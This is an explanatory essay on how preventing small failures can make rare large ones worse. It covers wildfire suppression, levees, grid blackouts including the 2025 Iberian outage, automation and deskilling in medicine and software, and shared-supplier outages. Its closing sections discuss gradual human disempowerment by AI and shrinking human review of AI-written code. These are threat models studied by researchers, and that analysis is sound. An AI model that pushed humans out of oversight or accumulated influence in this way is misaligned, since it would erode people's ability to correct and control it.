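A mild fire in a dry pine forest burns needles, fallen branches and young trees. If a crew puts it out, that fuel remains, more builds up, and the next fire burns hotter. Ecologists call this the *suppression paradox*. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a more immediate effect, the *suppression bias*. Crews can usually stop a slow fire on a damp day but not a fast one on a hot, windy day, so the fires that escape are mostly severe.

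This bias is hard to measure in real forests because people fight fires almost everywhere. Kreider and colleagues therefore simulated 5 million fires across 25 levels of dryness, and another 5 million across 25 levels of fuel. Each fire had five versions with the same weather and ground. In one version, nobody fought it. In three others, crews arrived after one, two or four hours and stopped mild fire more easily than intense fire. In the last, which the researchers called *progressive* suppression, crews let mild fire spread and concentrated on intense fire, except where it was too intense for any crew to stop.

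With the fastest response, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was more than twice as large as with no firefighting. On average, fires were as severe as unfought fires would be after another century of drying under a very-high-emissions climate scenario. Burned area also grew faster as conditions worsened.

| Response to fires | Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up |
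|---|---|---|
| Crews arrive within an hour | 14 | 19 |
| Nobody fights the fire | 39 | 94 |
| Progressive suppression | 44 | 133 |

Fast suppression still reduced the total area burned in the simulation, and the results don't show that firefighting causes more large fires. Suppose a forest would have 90 mild fires and 10 severe ones in a year, and crews put out 85 of the mild fires and one of the severe ones. Severe fires then rise from 10% of the total to 64% (9 of 14), even though there is one fewer of them. Part of the reason the burned area doubled faster is that it started smaller.

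The bias explains why a few fires account for most of the burned area. With the fastest response, the largest 1% of simulated fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, close to the 98% in American records. But suppression can cause a large fire that would not otherwise have happened only by leaving more fuel behind. The simulation omits this effect because it treats each fire as if there had been no earlier ones. Kreider and colleagues think this omission makes their estimate of the harm too low.

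The best-known field evidence on fuel comes from the US-Mexico border. In 1983 the geographer Richard Minnich used satellite images from 1972 to 1980 to compare chaparral, a dense and flammable shrubland, on the two sides. Crews in southern California fought nearly every fire, while people in northern Baja California mostly let fires burn. Baja had many small fires, and southern California had fewer, larger ones. Firefighting seemed to reduce the number of fires but not the area burned. Minnich argued that patches of recently burned ground stopped later fires in Baja, and that firefighters in California had prevented such patches from forming.

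Jon Keeley, C. J. Fotheringham and Marco Morais disputed this in 1999 using California's fire records. They found that shrubland fires had not become larger since 1910 and that large fires did not depend on old vegetation. Young chaparral also burns in the dry Santa Ana winds of autumn. They also found more fires where more people lived, and suggested that firefighting had offset the effect of the extra ignitions. Other critics pointed out that the two sides of the border differ in winds and land use, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of firefighting.

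The argument about fuel also fails in high, cold forests, such as Yellowstone's lodgepole pine forests, where fires are normally a century or more apart. A few decades of firefighting hardly change the amount of fuel there, and very large fires were normal before anyone fought them. The argument works best in dry ponderosa pine forests, where mild fires used to return every few years or decades. Even where flammable vegetation is plentiful, strong firefighting can do more good than harm. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports that in a simulated Mediterranean landscape, the strongest active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%, and large fires accounted for less of the burning.

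For dry forests, the main correction is *prescribed burning*, in which crews deliberately burn some of the fuel in mild weather. In 2024 Kimberley Davis and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of conifer forests in the western United States and found that prescribed burning, alone or combined with thinning, made later wildfires 62% to 72% less severe than in untreated forest. The benefit fades after about ten years, so crews have to repeat the work. It can be done on a large scale, since landowners in Florida burn about two million acres a year. Progressive suppression is another possible correction. Most of the evidence for it comes from the simulation, but protected areas, where crews fight fewer fires, do tend to have less severe ones.

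Both remedies cause smoke, and fires can escape. In 2022 two fires that the US Forest Service had set to reduce fuel escaped, merged and became the largest wildfire in New Mexico's recorded history. Many people also expect crews to put out every fire, and an official who lets one burn takes the blame if it spreads. Disaster isn't inevitable in these forests, because a correction exists and works. But Kreider and colleagues warn that there are fewer and fewer opportunities for progressive suppression as the climate dries and people build more houses in places that burn. The correction may therefore be much harder to make in thirty years.

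### Levees that attract houses

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off its floodplain. Once it stops the small floods, the land behind it seems safe and becomes more valuable, and people build there. A larger flood that breaks the levee or flows over it can then destroy more. The American geographer Gilbert White warned of this in the 1940s, and researchers now call it the *levee effect*.

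Whether the levee effect makes losses worse depends on which losses people count. Suppose a floodplain has buildings worth $100 million. Each year there is a 10% chance of a moderate flood, which destroys a tenth of their value, and a 0.5% chance of a large flood, which destroys 60%. A levee stops the moderate floods but not the large ones.

| | Average loss per year | Loss in a great flood |
|---|---|---|
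| No levee | $1.3 million | $60 million |
| Levee, same buildings | $0.3 million | $60 million |
| Levee, twice as many buildings | $0.6 million | $120 million |

The levee can make the largest disaster worse and still save money on average. With twice as many buildings, the great flood does twice as much damage, but the average loss is still less than half of what it was without the levee. The average loss would be higher only if the buildings were worth more than 4.3 times what they would have been without it.

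*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) gives the best estimate of how much building levees attract. It compared American areas that gained a levee with areas without one. New levees raised the rate of housing development by more than 50%, an effect that weakened over time but lasted for decades. If the number of buildings on a floodplain grew by 3% a year with a levee instead of 2% without one, there would be 63% more buildings after fifty years. In the example above, a great flood would then do 63% more damage, but the average loss would still be far lower than without a levee.

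House prices suggest that buyers put some value on levee protection. In their 2023 draft paper, *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, Bradt and Aldy compared repeated sales of the same homes and found that prices rose by 3% in protected areas and fell by 1% in nearby areas where the levee increased the danger. Levees can increase the danger nearby because water that can't spread over the protected land goes somewhere else.

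The example assumes that a great flood does the same damage to each building with or without the levee, which can be too optimistic. *Flood risk can be higher with levees than without them* (2016) describes a study of the Sny levee system on the Mississippi, which prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farms. Up to a third of the homes behind it, and 22% of the commercial buildings, had a higher risk of damage than they would have had without the levee, because a levee failure is so destructive. The levee also raised flood levels in Hannibal, Missouri, by up to eight feet.

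Total losses decreased on the Sny, but nobody has shown that this is the general rule. *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation* (2025) notes that many studies suggest levees increase total risk, because they attract building that adds more risk than the levees remove. But it finds that the size of the effect varies greatly with household behavior, which is hard to predict. Some research does not measure losses. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* describes one of the first attempts to measure the levee effect, but uses the term to mean only that towns expand on floodplains with levees. A town that expands behind a very high levee may still be safer than a small one behind a low levee.

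The most direct correction is to limit building. A 1982 law withdrew federal flood insurance and other subsidies from some undeveloped stretches of the American coast. In 2024 Hannah Druckenmiller and colleagues found that those places had less building and less flood damage than similar ones, and that the government saved money on flood claims. Landowners bore some of the cost because their land was worth less to developers. The researchers also found more building in neighbouring areas.

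A somewhat larger flood can reach buildings just outside a restricted flood zone. *How the 'Safe Development Paradox' Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, from ASFPM, an association of American floodplain managers, reports a study of more than 2,300 counties. As much as 24% of all development was within 250 metres of a 100-year floodplain, the land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. The researchers think the official maps encourage building just outside the floodplain boundary. Some of these buildings would be there anyway, because many towns grew up beside rivers.

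Where people have already built, engineers can give the river more room. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* lists moving levees back, digging bypass channels and removing some levees as ways to do this. The Netherlands spent about €2.3 billion on such works at more than thirty places, and the branches of the Rhine can now safely carry about 16,000 cubic metres of water a second, up from 15,000. Wider channels lower the water level for everyone along the river, whereas a higher levee can push water onto the neighbours. Widening a channel also takes land, so it is cheapest before anyone has built there.

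These corrections count against the claim that disaster is inevitable, because building behind a levee reaches a dangerous level only if governments allow it. Limiting it is politically difficult because local governments get tax revenue from new houses every year, while a great flood may not come during current officials' terms.

### Power lines upgraded one blackout at a time

Blackouts can spread because electricity takes every available path. When one line fails, its power moves to others, which may overload and fail in turn. In *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) used a model called OPA to study how a grid changes over many years of such failures.

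In each round of the simulation, demand for electricity grows slightly, and then some lines fail at random. The program calculates the cheapest way to supply customers through the remaining lines, and cuts customers off only when it can't supply them all. Each line that is now overloaded fails with a fixed probability. If any fail, the program redirects the power again, and this repeats until no more lines fail. After a blackout, engineers slightly increase the capacity of every line involved. They also add generators when spare generating capacity becomes too low.

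When a grid has plenty of spare capacity, it has few blackouts and its engineers upgrade few lines, so growing demand gradually uses up the spare capacity. Once the grid is overloaded, blackouts become frequent, and the upgrades that follow restore the spare capacity. Demand growth and upgrades balance when lines carry about 70% of their capacity on average, which is near the critical point, where one failure causes about one more. This is a form of self-organised criticality. In the models of railways and supply chains, the modeller chose the size of the safety margin, but in OPA it results from demand and upgrades. The modeller still assumes that engineers respond mainly to past blackouts and that demand never stops growing.

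Dobson and colleagues then changed the model so that operators dealt better with small problems, and no lines failed when fewer than ten were overloaded. Small blackouts became rarer, but after the grid had settled into a new balance, large ones were more common. This is probably because small blackouts had been prompting upgrades, and without them the grid had less spare capacity when a larger failure began. The researchers compared this to brush building up in forests where crews put out small fires. They presented the effect as a possibility and did not estimate how often it occurs.

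The OPA model fits the sizes of real blackouts fairly well. In one version, blackouts at least ten times as large are about four times as rare. The factor is between four and eight in records from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China, and between two and ten in North American records, depending on how researchers measure size. At a factor of four, large blackouts do more damage in total than small ones.

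This support is weaker than it appears, because other models produce similar blackout sizes. A simple model of spreading failures, with no engineers and no growth in demand, gives a figure of about three at its critical point. A version of highly optimized tolerance, the theory behind the planned forest, also fits the American data if it allows for some badly placed resources. The records are good evidence that failures spread, but they do not show that demand and upgrades keep returning the grid to its critical point. Dobson and colleagues say that how close real grids are to that point is an open question.

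Trends over time could be more informative. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) quotes a finding by Hines and colleagues that large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. This fits OPA, but also the simpler explanation that the efforts were too small. Dobson and colleagues expected American demand to keep growing, but it hardly changed between 2007 and 2020. If OPA is right, upgrades in those years should have moved the grid away from its critical point and made large blackouts rarer, once researchers allow for changes in the weather. That would be a much harder test than matching the distribution of blackout sizes.

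### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Full restoration took about twelve hours in Portugal and almost sixteen in Spain, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe in over twenty years and the first one due to excessive voltage.

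The explanation depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage. Power lines produce it when lightly loaded and absorb it when heavily loaded. Operators can remove a surplus by having power stations absorb it or by connecting devices called shunt reactors.

That morning, power had begun to swing across the grid. The Spanish and French operators calmed the swings with an agreed procedure that reduced the power on some lines, which raised the voltage. When the voltage was low during the swings, operators had disconnected shunt reactors to raise it. They had to reconnect the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use.

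Then solar, wind and solar-thermal plants in southern and western Spain began to disconnect. Within twenty seconds the grid lost about 2,000 megawatts in three steps. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. Four seconds after the third step, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. An automatic defence cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

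Some of this fits the OPA account. Each failure made the next more likely, and the safety margin was thin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while some generators could disconnect at 435 or 440. Portugal's limit was 420. Like the protection in the other cases, the measures against the swings also solved a smaller problem but brought the grid closer to a different, larger one.

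OPA's main mechanism, the overloading of lines, does not fit the Spanish case, where many lines were carrying too little power. OPA also assumes that the voltage is the same everywhere, so it could not have reproduced this blackout. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, contrasts the blackout with those of 2003 and 2006, in which one line after another failed. The margin was thin because of the voltage limits in force, not because demand had grown. The panel's published findings give no sign that Spain had become more fragile by preventing smaller blackouts.

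Spain had replaced much of its conventional generation with cheap solar and wind power, and most of these newer plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed. The switch to solar and wind did not require this. Spanish rules had required renewable plants to be able to control voltage for many years, but nobody used that ability (EPRI, 2025). Some people blamed the blackout on the loss of conventional plants' heavy spinning generators, whose inertia slows sudden changes in frequency. But UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe.

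The parties disagreed about who had failed. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that some generators had disconnected when they should not have and that others had broken the rules on voltage control. The panel agreed that some conventional generators had absorbed less reactive power than required. But it found that the rules set no deadline for responding, that falling short had no financial consequences, and that Red Eléctrica switched its own reactors by hand.

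### What spare capacity can do for a grid

The obvious way to prevent blackouts of the kind simulated in OPA is to keep more spare capacity, either by building more lines or sending less power through the existing ones. Dobson and colleagues point out that this costs money every year, while the blackout it prevents may be decades away. They do not assume that running a grid near its critical point is a mistake, since the savings might be worth the risk.

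Other models suggest that how engineers choose upgrades matters, as well as how much they spend. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) argues that large blackouts are inevitable if a grid keeps returning to its critical point. In its simulations, large blackouts become much less common when engineers strengthen the grid before it fails as well as repairing it afterwards. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) suggests that engineers may drive grids towards the critical point by upgrading lines one at a time and checking only that the grid can survive the loss of any single component. It also points to *islanding*, or splitting a failing grid into separate parts so that the whole grid doesn't go down. These results come from simulations, and there is less evidence from real grids than there is for prescribed burning.

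The remedies for the Iberian blackout are more specific and include better voltage control by generators and closer monitoring. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes them as technically ready for use, and PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) says that Spain has already adopted several measures. Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has also kept more gas-fired power stations running to steady the voltage, which makes electricity more expensive.

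A few years without another such blackout would be weak evidence that these measures work, just as a run of safe flights was weak evidence that the space shuttle was safe. Engineers can learn more by testing how generators and reactors respond when the voltage rises. This case gives little support to the inevitability claim, because the country already had solar plants that could have controlled the voltage and reactors that nobody had connected in time.

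## What automation does to the ability to recover

The Spanish and Portuguese grids were running again within sixteen hours because engineers knew how to restart them, whereas Alfvén's survivors could not keep their power stations going. The same failure can be brief and expensive in one society and disastrous in another, depending on whether people can repair the system or manage without it in the meantime. Automation might weaken that ability even while it improves everything else.

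### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why better machines can leave people less able to take over from them. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, wrote that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in if it fails, two jobs that are harder than they look.

A practised operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the process swing back and forth. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched an automated process for several years may be a beginner again, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it,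 but a person who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

People also have trouble monitoring an automated system, because after about half an hour they can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. The machine can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. She also reported a concern that later supervisors would never have learned the skills that the first ones gained by running the plant by hand.

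Loss of skill does not have to make accidents more common. Suppose a plant's crews take over from the automation 50 times a year and mishandle 1% of these takeovers, causing one accident every two years. Better automation then cuts the number of takeovers to one a year, and the crews, now out of practice, mishandle 20% of them. Each takeover is twenty times as likely to cause an accident, but accidents happen only once every five years. The plant would be worse off only if the crews mishandled more than half of their takeovers. That is possible because the crews now face only the emergencies that the automation cannot handle.

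Automation seems to have helped airlines more than it has hurt them, since flying became much safer while cockpits became more automated. But pilots have lost some skill at flying by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that airline pilots with less recent practice flew simulated landing approaches less accurately by hand. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew put the plane into a stall and did not recognise it, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

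Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also suggested that engineers design machines that fail obviously, and have them shut down automatically where that is safe and inexpensive. If a process can fail within seconds, no reliable automatic response exists, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build it. Disaster is therefore not inevitable on her account, but her argument implies that people will neglect practice, because it takes time from production and seems pointless while the machine works, as maintenance did in the capability trap.

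### Doctors who looked for polyps without AI

Loss of skill can be measured in medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of patients prevent more cancers. Artificial intelligence (AI) can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Colorectal Cancer* summarises a 2025 analysis of 28 randomised trials, which found that AI raised the detection rate by 20% in relative terms.

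Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Their paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), covered four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the system switched on or off automatically according to the date of the examination. The 19 doctors averaged 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

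The patients were slightly different in the second period, but the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, although there were too few for a precise comparison. The bigger weakness is that nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned against blaming AI alone. The doctors may also have been busier, since the 19 of them did 1,382 of the colonoscopies counted in the second period, with and without AI, 74% more than in the first.

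A Norwegian trial with a different design found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
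|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse afterwards, five did better and two were unchanged, which is about what chance would produce.

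The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial also excluded the smallest polyps, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Some doctors may have improved just because they were still learning, which could hide some loss of skill. For the experienced group, the margin of error still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%.

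Other evidence is also mixed. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors in Japan for three years and found no decline in how well they performed colonoscopies without AI. An editorial on their work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, though Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors may have been improving with time anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later did better than those who had not, but the study included only six doctors. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in just one study, the Polish one.

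Critics of the Polish study also disagreed about what a decline would mean. In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called it *skill reallocation*. Doctors who trust the AI to spot polyps may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to remove. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. They propose regular sessions with the AI off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

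Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not to settle the matter. They added that lost skill could make AI look more useful than it is. Suppose a doctor used to find adenomas in 28% of patients, and now finds them in 30% with AI but only 22% without it. A trial comparing the doctor's current rates with and without AI would show a gain of 8 percentage points, although detection has risen only 2 points since before AI arrived. If this happened widely, it would cast doubt on the first of the four conditions, that the gain was real.

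If AI raised adenoma detection from 28% to 34%, a clinic that switched it off for one patient in ten to keep its doctors in practice would miss adenomas in about six more patients per thousand. That is a modest harm for keeping a skill, but it falls on specific patients, and a hospital may find it hard to justify to them.

None of these studies lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's concern about successors. The Polish and the experienced Norwegian doctors had all learned to find polyps by eye. If people regain a lost skill within months, the loss is a small problem in an emergency that lasts for months. Alfvén's survivors are closer to a generation that never learned the skill and so has nothing to recover.

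### Programmers who write more code than people read

People can also lose the ability to recover from software failures. They need to understand a program to repair it, and AI can now write programs faster than people can read them.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had started using Cursor, a code editor in which AI can write and change whole files, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, programmers on the Cursor projects added roughly three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain had disappeared after two months. The projects also had lasting increases in warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults (30%) and in complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow (42%).

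This looks like the capability trap, and He and colleagues found that projects grow more slowly after their code becomes more complex. But by their estimate, complexity would have to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the gain from Cursor, and the observed increases were far smaller. They think many developers got frustrated with the tool and stopped using it, but their data could not show this directly, because a settings file shows only that somebody had tried Cursor.

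Much of the extra complexity also came from the projects having more code. After adjusting for the amount of code, the projects had no more warnings than other projects, but their complexity was still 9% higher. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and they adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when AI models were much weaker than they are now.

A later study led by the same researcher, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), found a large gain that did last. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. The study measured output in *pull requests*, batches of changes that a colleague normally checks before they become part of the program. These rose from 21.2 a month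 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI accounted for only part of that increase. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months to account for changes that affected everyone, and put AI's contribution at about 1.5 times. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. But in code repositories created before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was too small to distinguish from chance.

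Developers made more pull requests that undid earlier work, but the number of these rose more slowly than the total, so their share (the *revert rate*) stayed flat or fell slightly. If the extra code had been bad, this share would probably have risen. Developers were also no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after their AI-written code went in. These results count against the idea that every gain in output hides an equal loss of quality. However, the two studies measured different kinds of quality. Only the first measured complexity, while the second measured reverts and quick fixes, which reveal faults that somebody notices soon. He, Agarwal and colleagues say that they cannot rule out extra maintenance work or later failures.

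The paper found a change in who checks the code. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. Of these, the number that no human had reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, but the share with one fell from about 39% to 21%.

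The pattern in open-source software is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 code repositories belonging to AI developers and related organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same as before AI agents arrived, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 points lower. That gap vanished when each contributor counted equally, so a few very productive people may account for it. For the heaviest users of automation, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% at the start of 2024. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review, and that projects approved newcomers' contributions faster than core members'.

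Unread code reduces a society's safety margin, as smaller stocks and fewer spare minutes do. This makes no difference on an ordinary day, but when a program fails, engineers have to work out what it does before they can fix it, unless the AI that wrote it is available and can explain it. None of these studies measured whether repairs have become slower. A company could find out by timing repairs to reviewed and unreviewed code of similar size.

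### When everyone has the same supplier

A hospital whose computers fail can send patients to a nearby hospital, unless that hospital's computers have failed too. Suppose each of 100 hospitals runs its own system, and each system is down on 1% of days, independently of the others. On an average day one hospital is down, and the chance that ten or more are down together is less than one in ten million. Then all 100 switch to the same system from one supplier, which is down on only 0.5% of days. The switch is sensible for each hospital because it halves the number of failures, but about twice a year all 100 now fail on the same day. Eubanks describes this danger, in which a single event destroys every copy.

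On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft, which made that estimate, said it was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike published the cause in a technical report that August. Its software checked for attacks with rules that could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program that applied the rules received only 20. This caused no crashes until new rules used the last one, which no earlier rule had done. The program then read a part of memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had missed the mismatch, and the company sent this type of update to all its customers at once.

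CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the computers that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to receive a correction. Technicians had to go to machines one by one, start them in a special mode and delete a file. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows customers' machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main rivals recovered sooner from the same fault. Some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand and some hospitals went back to paper, because they still had people who could do this.

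Cloudflare carries and protects the traffic of about a fifth of all websites. Its outage on 18 November 2025 stopped ChatGPT, the social network X and other services from working for many users. According to Cloudflare's account, published the same day, an engineer's change to a database's access rules caused a query to return duplicate entries. The query built a file that helped Cloudflare recognise automated visitors. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that read it, and the software crashed on machines across the network.

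Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and this one did not. The query ran every five minutes on a database that engineers had only partly updated, so it sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Some customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel to route their traffic elsewhere, because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that had failed.

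Cloudflare's traffic was largely back to normal about three hours after the failure began, and everything was working within six. Its engineers could still reach the company's machines, so they replaced the bad file once for everybody. The CrowdStrike repair took days because the fault had also blocked the way to send the fix. Sharing a supplier can therefore speed up recovery or slow it down, depending on whether the supplier can still deliver a fix after the failure.

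Neither event was a disaster in the strict sense, and neither supports the claim that good performance required the danger. Security companies need to send out updates quickly because attackers are quick. But CrowdStrike could have sent the update to a small group of machines first, as it began to do afterwards, and would have lost little time. Cloudflare also promised safer releases, but on 5 December 2025, before it had finished that work, another change spread across its network within seconds and disrupted more than a quarter of its web traffic for about 25 minutes.

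### A decline made of sensible steps

The most far-reaching version of the survivors' fear is that people could lose control of their own society without any breakdown to warn them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They begin by observing that institutions serve people partly because institutions depend on people. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate if it treats them badly enough.

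AI that does these jobs better and more cheaply would remove the need for people to do them. If a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike is a serious threat. If machines do most of the work and taxes on wages bring in only 5%, the same strike hardly matters. Competition can bring this about even if no machine is hostile and nobody wants it. A firm that replaces its staff undercuts those that do not, and a state that automates its army and offices gains on its rivals, so each has a good reason to keep automating whatever the others do.

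In their account, the losses also reinforce one another. Firms that earn more from AI have more money to influence laws, and a state that depends on those firms for revenue has less reason to listen to voters. AI systems that produce most news and entertainment could make the change seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people permanently unable to change course, even if each AI system did roughly what its owner asked. In the extreme case, people might be unable to get what they need to live.

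Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a different route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts *decisive* risk, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with *accumulative* risk. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, weak computer security and economic disruption, interact and wear down a society's resilience until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived.

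The risk of collapse depends on how well society recovers from shocks as well as on how often they come. This is close to the view of Alfvén's survivors that a sound society would have withstood a run of bad luck. Suppose a severe shock comes once every ten years on average, and society fails to recover from 1% of such shocks. The risk of collapse is then about 0.1% a year. If society instead fails to recover from 20% of them, the risk rises to about 2% a year, although shocks are no more common. Even then, there is about an 82% chance that the next ten years pass without a collapse, so people could easily miss the change.

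Both arguments support the tendency claim more than the inevitability claim. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to stop the decline, such as limiting AI systems' influence and giving people better means to act together. Kasirzadeh presents her argument as a hypothesis that deserves as much attention as sudden catastrophe.

### Replies, and the steps with data behind them

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* that the process the paper describes is implausible if AI systems reliably and cheaply do what their users intend. People could then ask their own AI whether they were losing influence and what to do about it, and have it bargain on their behalf. This is a strong reply to the idea that people would lose power without noticing. It is a weaker reply to the idea that competition would drive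 them to give up power, because people may contribute to a harmful outcome even when they foresee it. For example, herders who share a pasture may each add another animal even though they know that overgrazing will ruin it.

Farming once employed most people in Europe and North America and now employs a few percent, yet the change did not leave ordinary people poorer or less powerful. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that displaced farm workers found other useful work, and that AI might leave people none. But people can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners produce little that a government can tax, yet governments spend enormous sums on them because they vote. That spending may depend on workers who expect to be pensioners one day. Still, it shows that institutions can keep serving people they do not need, at least while elections work.

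States funded by oil are the nearest real test, since their governments need taxpayers less. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and found no sign that growing oil income made them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined the same data and found that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, once governments had taken the revenue from foreign companies. If they are right, the political effect of a new source of wealth depends largely on who receives the income, which laws can change.

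Two of the replies from 2026 report measurements. In the Norwegian trial, doctors performed as well after using AI as before, and in the study of 802 developers, the revert rate did not rise as output doubled. Both results are evidence against the assumption that people lose something every time a machine helps them. They do not test the later steps of the argument, because the doctors kept their jobs and the developers still decided what to build.

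The first steps are the best documented. Automation often benefits those who adopt it, though experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing from theirs. People then check a smaller share of the work, as the company's review figures show. Researchers disagree about whether this also lowers people's skill or the quality of their work, and the studies that measured the largest losses have weaker evidence about what caused them. Sharing suppliers makes failures happen at the same time, but so far people have recovered within hours or days.

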